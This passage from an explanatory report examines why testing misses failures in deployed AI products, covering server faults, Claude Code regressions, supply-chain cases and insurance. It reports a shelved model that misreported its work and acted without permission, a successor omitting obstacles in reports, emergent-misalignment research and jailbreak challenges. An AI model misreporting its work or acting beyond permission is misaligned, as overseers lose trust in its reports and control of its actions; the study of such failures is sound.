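| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Poorer responses from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to mid-September |
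| Engineers misconfigured the servers that use one type of chip | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English responses, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, mishandled the choice of tokens | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the options | Late August to 12 September |

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

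The compiler fault was harder to track down because it came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

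Anthropic's checks included standard benchmarks, safety tests, staff trials and releases to small groups before wider ones. These checks missed the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints began in early August but at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers had trouble finding examples to reproduce.

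Even a large benchmark can miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a set of tasks, but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls to 79.92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, testers would need to run about 4 million tasks before the fault and 4 million after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls to 78.4%, and testers would need about 10,000 tasks each time. If engineers instead sent tasks to each type of server and compared the results, they would need only about 300 per type.

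Tests also have to run on the systems that customers use. Neither a benchmark nor a replay of past conversations would reveal the misrouting if it ran on a separate, correctly configured server. Anthropic responded by planning to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which ordinary software can do with little computation.

The misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others. The rate also varied by cloud provider. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, so a vendor testing the same model through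 Google would almost certainly have missed the fault.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code's users again complained of worse responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to the product, none of which altered the underlying models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details.

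On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses sometimes made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could restore the old setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off. The tests had detected the loss in quality, so Anthropic's mistake was misjudging how much users would mind.

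A second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing, and it began to repeat itself and use tools oddly.

The faulty code got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

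System-theoretic process analysis might have helped here. One of its standard questions is what happens if an action stops too soon or lasts too long, which fits an instruction to delete reasoning once. Asking it would have given an analyst a reason to test a session for several turns after an hour's break. Anthropic later tried two of its models on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

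The third change was an instruction to keep most final responses under 100 words and the text between tool calls under 25. It went live on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing with no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

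Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. It has promised to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers have, and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had reflected real problems and that the models had not caused them.

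### Why more of the same tests would not have helped

These failures got through testing for four reasons, and some cases involved more than one. A company might have no test for the problem, use test inputs unlike those in real use, overrule a warning, or test the model when the fault lies elsewhere in the product.

| Failure | Approximate time in use | Why it got through | Would more of the same tests have helped? |
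|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to eat rocks | Up to two weeks | Test inputs unlike real use | No, because they were typical queries |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Five days | No test for it; testers' doubts overruled | No, because users liked it |
| Misrouted requests | Six weeks | Fault outside the model | Only with a huge number of tests through the live servers |
| Less reasoning by default | Five weeks | Warning overruled | No, because tests had already shown a small loss |
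| Reasoning lost after a break | Two weeks | Fault outside the model; test conditions unlike real use | Only if they included a long break |
| Limits on response length | Four days | Tests too narrow; fault outside the model | No, because the problem appeared only in a broader set |

Each reason has a different remedy. If the letter assistant's vendor has no test for flattery, it needs to write one. If its tests leave out pasted email threads, the vendor needs to add inputs from real use. If a tester's doubts don't affect the decision to release, the vendor has to change who can delay a release. And if the fault is in the servers or the surrounding software, the vendor has to test the complete product and keep testing it after release.

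An average can obscure a common failure that is concentrated in one part of a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, which OpenAI did not consider especially alarming. Several months later, with GPT-5.4, investigators traced the overuse to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as common there as in the rest of ChatGPT. A test using only the standard personality would have missed most of the effect. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also overused the word.

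### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had fallen short in internal tests of whether it followed people's intentions.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. The letter assistant would be doing something similar if it claimed to have checked a customer's order when it had not, or sent a letter that the clerk had only asked it to draft.

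The new model did reportedly improve on laziness, the tendency to do less work than the user asked for (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model that asks for permission less often may finish more work, so a test that counted only completed tasks could have favoured the version that OpenAI rejected.

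In this case, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour and an earlier model for comparison, and it was willing to let the results stop a release. In May 2025, by its own account, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. The decision fits the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny over several security incidents that summer, and outsiders can't tell how much the scrutiny influenced the decision.

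Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and adds that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name the two safety tests on which the model had done worse. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell how large a decline was enough to stop the release. Because the model never reached the public, no one can compare those results with live use, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the cancellation prevented serious harm or was unnecessary.

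After cancelling the earlier version, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that the successor did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI therefore accepted some decline in how openly a model describes its work, though this does not show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse in this respect than the cancelled version.

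### What case reports leave out

Companies mostly write post-mortems about failures that have already attracted attention. Google said it was responding to the publicity, and both of Anthropic's investigations followed a rise in complaints. Common failures are more likely to produce complaints. If the letter assistant's 20 invented refund promises a month are spread across 200 client firms, each firm will see one about every ten months and may blame the clerk. The vendor might never learn of the pattern, let alone publish a report on it. So although several failures in these reports were common, most failures that testing misses may be rare.

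Each company also chooses which figures to publish. Google gave a rate for policy violations but not for wrong answers. Anthropic gave the share of requests affected by the misrouting but not by the other two server faults, and OpenAI gave no rate for flattery. Articles by journalists and bloggers add little independent evidence, because they rely largely on the same post-mortems. Much of the coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra draws on a single report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Statements that embarrass a company, such as OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers, are probably more reliable than those that reassure customers, but outsiders can't check either against the original records.

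Finally, warnings look clearer in hindsight, including the GPT-4o testers' sense that the model felt off. In its post-mortem, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates are harmful, and testers have doubts about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 good ones. Then 8 of the 35 doubtful updates, or 23%, would be harmful, and a manager who blocked all 35 would hold back 27 good updates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 8 would do and how long it takes to investigate a doubt. A vendor could measure how often its testers' doubts are right by asking them to write down their doubts before each release and checking the results a few months later.

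## When the product is sold to other firms

The vendor of the letter assistant built it on another company's model and sells it to 200 firms. A bad letter can therefore involve the model's developer, the vendor, the client firm and the clerk who asked for the letter. Each knows something about how the letter went wrong, but often none knew enough to foresee it.

### Who sees what

| | Sees | Can change | Hears complaints from |
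|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its model, as far as contracts allow, but seldom what they are for | The model and the servers that run it | Vendors |
| Vendor | Its own instructions, and whatever conversations its clients let it read | The product's instructions and checks, and the choice of model | Client firms |
| Client firm | Its own documents and its clerks' requests | Its documents, settings and working rules | Its customers |
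| End user (the clerk) | One request and one draft at a time | The request, and the letter before it goes out | Colleagues, and sometimes customers |

The first column does not list the customer who receives the letter. She may be the first person harmed, but she has no dealings with the vendor and may not know that AI generated the letter.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a firm can see its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The developer does not know that some of the letters answer complaints about gas heaters, and the heater firm does not know how the developer tested the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks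 reliably. They make a legal and technical argument about how such services are built and sold, and did not measure how often this lack of knowledge leads to harm.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Other risks arise only when several firms' technologies are combined, so the firms have no knowledge of them to pass on.

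### A failure at one client

Suppose one of the 200 clients is a home insurer. It has given the assistant its policy booklets for 2023 and 2026, and only the 2023 policy covers flood damage. The vendor has instructed the assistant to quote whichever passage best matches the customer's question. Once in 1,000 conversations, the assistant quotes the old booklet and wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers her flooded kitchen. The vendor's instructions work well for the other 199 clients, and both booklets are genuine.

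If the 2 million monthly conversations are spread evenly, each client has 10,000, and the insurer sends ten of these letters a month. No other client sends any, so the failure rate across all clients is

10 / 2,000,000 = 5 in a million

A test of 3,000 conversations drawn from all clients has a chance of only about 1.5% of showing the failure:

1 − (1 − 0.000005)^3,000 ≈ 0.015

Dividing the test equally among clients does not help. Each client would get 15 conversations, and the insurer's 15 would again have a 1.5% chance of including a bad letter. By the rule of three, showing that no client has a failure rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 conversations without a failure for each client, or 600,000 in all.

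A vendor that can run 60,000 conversations could run 300 for each client, which gives it a 26% chance of seeing the flood letter. It could instead run 3,000 for each of the 20 clients that look riskiest, which gives a 95% chance if the insurer is among them. The second plan is better only if the vendor has more than about a 27% chance of including the insurer, and picking 20 clients at random gives 10%. An analyst who asked every client whether it had uploaded more than one version of the same document would do much better than random.

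The full test of 600,000 letters would not be conclusive either if the grader makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good letters, as assumed earlier, each client would have about three false alarms, and the insurer would have nearly six flags in total. But about 17 of the other 199 clients would have six or more flags by chance, so someone would still have to read the flagged letters.

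After release, the insurer is better placed than the vendor to notice wrong promises of flood cover. Ten a month will probably produce disputed claims, which all arrive at the same office. The vendor is better placed to notice invented refund promises, because each client sees too few of them to notice a pattern. A vendor therefore needs its clients' complaints both in total and by client.

### Traffic that the vendor cannot read

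Replaying past conversations would help with both failures if the vendor had the conversations. Clients' letters contain names, debts and illnesses, and the clients' contracts may forbid the vendor to read the letters.

Williams and colleagues left business traffic out of OpenAI's replay study, including everything sent through the API, the connection by which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. They also excluded Temporary Chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The letter assistant would reach its model through an API, so a forecast of this kind covers none of its conversations. A vendor may still learn from it that a new model lies about tools more often than the last one, but the size of the change could be quite different in business letters.

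If only 50 of the 200 clients let the vendor read their conversations, those 50 will probably be the clients with the least sensitive letters and are unlikely to include a home insurer.

The vendor could instead send its grader to the clients and ask them to return only the totals. At the insurer, the grader would flag about nine bad letters and ten good ones each month, and an employee could read all 19 in an afternoon. The other clients would have about ten letters each to read. But this works only if the insurer adds the current policy's flood exclusion to the grader's criteria. Without it, the grader would pass the bad letters, because they are polite and accurately quote a genuine document.

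### What clients change

The two policy booklets are one example of how a client changes a product after the vendor has tested it. Clients also add their own instructions and bring their own users. Fullpath, which sells a chatbot for car dealers called *Agentic Chat*, advertises on its product page that each dealer can adjust how the chatbot handles questions about prices or stock, and can turn it off on particular pages. These settings make the product more useful, but they mean the vendor's test of the standard version covers a product that few dealers use.

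Some clients also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The heater firm might fine-tune it on 5,000 of its old letters so that the assistant writes in the firm's style.

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and used another model to score the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Both models helped with harmful requests more often after the training, although the effect was smaller than with examples chosen to weaken safeguards. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples cost less than 20 cents and removed most of its safeguards.

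Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment measured only whether the models complied with openly harmful requests, and an assistant could keep refusing those while becoming more likely to invent refunds. Qi and colleagues' warning to managers still applies. They imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for schools and does not retest it because it trusts the developer's original safety training.

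Betley and colleagues later found a stranger side effect, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code in which the assistant never mentioned the security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Experts surveyed before publication had not expected this result.

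Other kinds of training data can have a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sport. The models answered each of 168 questions outside their training subject eight times, and between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Researchers in this field choose training data to produce the effect, so these rates don't predict the results for a firm that trains on honest letters. The heater firm would have more reason to worry if its old letters routinely misled customers about safety.

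Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training damages a model's answers to some questions much more than to others, so a short test might include only questions the model still answers well. They could partly predict which questions would be affected by examining the model's internal activity before the training. If this proves reliable, a developer could warn clients where to look. Clients that fine-tune through a developer's API usually can't access the weights, so they couldn't make the prediction themselves or use most of the methods for measuring rare failures with fewer samples.

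If all 200 clients fine-tuned the assistant, the vendor would have 200 new models to test.

### A helpline charity and its supplier

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded the development of Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the psychologists who designed Tessa limited it to prewritten responses because they considered AI unready for these users. They tested and studied that version. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot for NEDA, added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers.

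In May 2023, NEDA was closing its human helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

Cass's founder said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Whether or not the contract covered the change, the psychologists' research no longer described the product.

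Plenty of websites offer the same dieting advice, and a grader written for the general public would probably have passed it, but it was dangerous for the people who were asking. NEDA could recognise this failure but says it did not know that it needed to look. Cass, which could change the system, was less likely to recognise the failure.

As early as October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks. Cass's founder said this text was written in advance, but one of the designers denied that her team had written it. The founder also said that an answer from the generative feature had broken NEDA's guidelines early in 2023 and that NEDA had reported it. NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident he meant, and he declined to give details because of Cass's privacy policy. With a shared record of complaints, NEDA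 might have learned months earlier that Tessa was generating its own answers.

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, a software engineer noticed that the chatbot on a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did. His screenshots spread, and another visitor got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1, though the agreement was not legally binding (Business Insider, *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023).

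The vendor, Fullpath, learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic and from a post an employee had seen. The company quickly switched off the chatbot for that dealer. When a reporter called the dealer, a salesperson knew of some strange activity on the website but little else. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, contacted The Autopian to stress that individual dealers had signed up for the tool and that it came from a third party.

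Fullpath could read the conversations and work out what had happened. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and said that 99% had failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Horwitz is Fullpath's chief executive and chose what counted as a failure, though Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Several hundred dealers were using the chatbot, so a trick that worked on one website might well have worked on many others.

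### Two recent cases

Outsiders also found the problem in a talking teddy bear called Kumma. The supply chain was short because the vendor, FoloToy, sold the bear directly to families.

 

The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had poor safeguards against inappropriate content. CP24 (2025) reported that the bear had given advice about sex and where to find knives, and that FoloToy had suspended sales and begun a safety audit. According to Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended*, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting children. A developer can suspend a vendor like this only after learning what the vendor's product is doing.

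Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, had used the chatbot Olive since 2018. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* says the company upgraded it with Google's Gemini in January 2026, before reports that Olive had been rambling about its mother. As with Tessa, a company had added generative features to an older chatbot. The upgrade may not have caused the odd replies, since parts of the older system may have remained in use.

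Because outsiders made these failures public, the cases probably make vendors and clients look less watchful than they are.

### When a narrow use is easier to test

Horwitz argued that real shoppers, unlike the pranksters, ask about a brake light or a service appointment. A product with such a limited use should be easier to test than ChatGPT.

This is right when the system can do no more than its purpose requires. Suppose a dental practice uses the letter assistant only to confirm appointments. The receptionist picks a patient and an appointment from a list and cannot enter anything else, and ordinary software checks the date and time in each letter against the diary. The practice knows what its inputs will be, and each letter has a right answer. If a test of 3,000 letters finds no wrong appointments, the practice can put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of such errors, and the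 software can keep checking every letter after release. The original Tessa was even narrower, since its designers could read every response it could give.

The argument fails if users can type anything they like to a general-purpose model. The dealer's chatbot was meant to sell cars, but it could still write computer programs. A narrow purpose can also make a failure worse, as when Tessa gave dieting advice to people seeking help for eating disorders.

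A test of a narrow use also applies only while that use stays the same. If the dental practice later lets receptionists add a sentence of their own, the test no longer covers what they type. The saving also applies to only one client at a time. Each of the 200 firms can manage a test of 3,000 conversations and knows its own correct answers, but testing for all of them would take the vendor 600,000 conversations, which may be too many. However, Cobbe and colleagues point out that many customers of AI services are small firms without the expertise to judge those services.

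### Who has to answer for a bad letter

The client firm usually faces the customer's claim. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a chatbot that had told a passenger about a nonexistent discount policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, according to the University of Sydney's (2026) summary. The dispute was between the airline and its passenger, so the decision did not settle what a supplier might owe a client.

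*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a Syracuse University law journal, argues that American courts should reach similar results by applying existing law on agents who speak for a business. It cites an anonymous online post from February 2026 about a chatbot that offered 80% off to a customer, who then ordered goods worth more than £8,000. A court might treat that customer differently depending on whether he honestly believed the offer or had talked the chatbot into it, as the visitor did with the $1 car.

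If the home insurer has to honour its flood letters, it may try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer. Contracts often make this difficult. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers of AI services disclaim responsibility for the results of using those services, while keeping the right to change or withdraw them. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms, so the loss can stay with the firm that had the least influence over the model.

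Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act that was under discussion in 2023. They objected that a firm using an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could have become responsible for how somebody else had trained and tested it. The Act adopted in 2024 partly addresses this objection. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have generally had to document the models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

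The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, to give the firms that use them instructions that cover known risks. A firm that puts a system that wasn't high-risk to a high-risk use can legally become its provider, but the original provider generally has to supply information and technical help. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

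An ordinary letter assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so its vendor would mostly benefit from the duty on developers. The vendor might learn from the documentation that the model sometimes confuses similar documents, but it would not learn that one client has uploaded two policy booklets.

### One fault at many clients

So far the clients' failures have been separate, but a faulty update to a shared model can affect every client on the same day. This matters especially to their insurers.

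Suppose each of the 200 firms has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is about one in 25,000, so an insurer with $10 million in reserve is fairly safe. If a fault in the shared model makes all 200 firms fail together, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other.

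Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made this point about much larger sums. He said insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims at once, The Decoder reported. aicentral's *The coverage gap* attributes this danger to businesses' reliance on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

It is hard to establish how many firms depend on the same model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations, and discusses how a problem at one important supplier could spread to many others. But public documents omit private deals, and the researchers began their search with 36 model providers, so the map is most complete around those companies. An insurer cannot use it to work out how many of its customers would suffer from one faulty update.

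Firms that use the same model may not share every fault. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 affected far more requests through Amazon's service than through Google's. A vendor can also limit the damage by giving each update to ten of its 200 clients before the rest, so that a fault affecting every client harms ten firms instead of 200. This would do little about a failure like the flood letters, because the insurer would have only a 5% chance of being among ten clients chosen at random.

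Insurers have begun to limit their exposure. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to general liability policies:

| Clause | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
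| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

These clauses exclude a single claim as well as 10,000 related ones. If a gas leak hurt a customer of the heater firm and the injury counted as arising from the assistant, CG 40 47 could leave the firm without cover. General liability policies do not usually cover an invented refund anyway, because it is a financial loss. The vendor might have a separate policy for professional errors, but National Law Review's *Client Alert* warns that insurers are also rewriting policies that never mentioned AI failures but used to cover them.

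It is unclear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. A lawyer Jergler interviewed had seen more insurers ask regulators for permission to use them, but expected their use to become known only as policies came up for renewal. AIG applied for permission but said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

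Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, expects a mixture of exclusions and separate policies for AI liability, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Chubb CEO Greenberg*. He also expects standards for the use and management of AI that would help insurers tell good risks from bad ones. To price such a policy for the letter assistant, an insurer would need to know how failures are distributed among the clients and which failures share a cause, neither of which can be worked out from a pooled failure rate of 5 in a million.

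## What the methods cost

A developer would need to run about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. That would cost about $6,000 for the letter assistant, while running an AI agent 300,000 times could cost $1.5 million. Both figures are illustrative, because few real ones are public. AI companies publish their prices per token, and researchers publish what some of their benchmarks cost to run. But developers rarely disclose what they spend on red teams, and none seems to have published what it pays for an outside audit.

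### The price of one conversation

Providers charge one price for each token a model reads and a higher price for each token it writes. *TraceBench* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in simulated data, lists $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12 for the same amounts. If the vendor's instructions and the customer's complaint total 1,000 tokens and the letter is 300 tokens, GPT-5.5 writes the letter for 1.4 cents, and Gemini can grade it for about 0.4 cents. Rounded up, the total is 2 cents a conversation.

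Providers usually also charge for the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. An extra 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the price to nearly 8 cents, and the total for the test to about $23,000. The vendor can't reduce the bill by using a cheaper model, because it has to test the model it sells.

It is unclear whether such tests will become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18. Newer models are often larger and write much more reasoning, which can outweigh the lower price of each token. If the trend continued, a vendor content with today's quality might pay $600 to $1,200 for the same test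 next year, but one that always moved to the best model could pay more than it does now. These estimates are rough, especially for software engineering, where the data are compatible with anything from a modest price rise to a 32-fold annual fall.

### Rarity, length and human review

The cost depends mainly on how rare the failure is, how long each run takes and how much a person has to read. In these examples, reviewers earn $50 an hour and take two minutes to review a letter or half an hour to review the record of an agent's work. The grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good results, as before.

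| Test | Runs | Generation and grading | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, failure of 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $6,000 | $500 for flagged letters |
| Letters, failure of 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $600,000 | $50,000 for flagged letters |
| Agent runs at $5 each, failure of 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million | $7,500 for flagged runs |
| Letters, failure of 1 in 100,000, with a person reading every letter | 300,000 | $6,000 | $500,000 |

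Agent runs cost more because agents work in many steps and often use hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 each. For one set of 50 programming tasks, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists total costs from $4 to $1,600, or 8 cents to $32 a task. Long runs can cost even more. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents work through a long replay of world events, one run cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another.

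Hugging Face estimates that running every test on the leaderboard eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A vendor also has to pay for testing again whenever the product changes. If the letter assistant were updated monthly, a $6,000 test would cost $72,000 a year.

Most methods for making benchmarks cheaper are designed to preserve the ranking of models. One method that Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that agents solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts, which cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This would be a poor way to look for rare failures, because it discards the tasks on which an agent almost always succeeds.

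Stopping runs early can also miss failures. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed. That may be enough for a score, but testers would not notice if the agent deleted the wrong files in its last step. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise found that limiting an agent's computing can lead testers to underestimate what it can do.

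Human review is expensive even for small tests. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) used simulated users and an automated judge to test a chat product on 108 scenarios for 17 cents. He estimated that human evaluation would cost just over $1,000, or 6,272 times as much. This is one developer's estimate for one product, and people still need to check that the automated judge is right.

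The methods that measure a known failure with fewer samples take engineering time to build. An engineer paid $100 an hour who spends four weeks building one costs $16,000, which is more than the method could save on a $6,000 test. If it cut the cost of a $600,000 test tenfold, it would save $540,000 in testing costs. A vendor should also try a few hundred runs before paying for all of them. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one agent's results because of a data leak they found only after paying for the runs.

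### Paying people to find failures

The best public figures for expert red-teaming come from attempts to bypass safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. At an illustrative $100 an hour, their time would be worth more than $300,000. Instead of wages, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for success.

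According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with a similar system in a public challenge in February 2025, and four teams shared $55,000. The payout came to about 18 cents an exchange, and was that low only because most participants earned nothing.

OpenAI's rewards vary with the kind of fault. In July 2026, it doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats its safeguards on a whole set of biological questions. Its public safety programme pays up to $7,500 for faults in its agents, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Researchers can earn $100,000 for reporting critical security flaws (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*).

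A bounty costs little if nobody finds anything, but then the company doesn't know how hard anyone looked. The rules can also exclude rare failures. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for requiring reported safety faults to be reproducible at least half the time. Under such a rule, a clerk could claim a reward for the pasted email thread, which triggers the failure every time, but not for a refund promise that appears at random in one letter out of 100,000.

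OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Renting that much computing at an illustrative $1.50 an hour would cost about $1 million. Few vendors could afford this, and it would do little for those mainly worried about ordinary errors, such as a polite letter that states the wrong terms.

### Delay and access

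Computing time accounts for little of the delay. If each conversation takes ten seconds, 300,000 of them would take 35 days one after another, but about eight hours with 100 running at once. People need longer than that to read the flagged letters, agree on a fix and test again.

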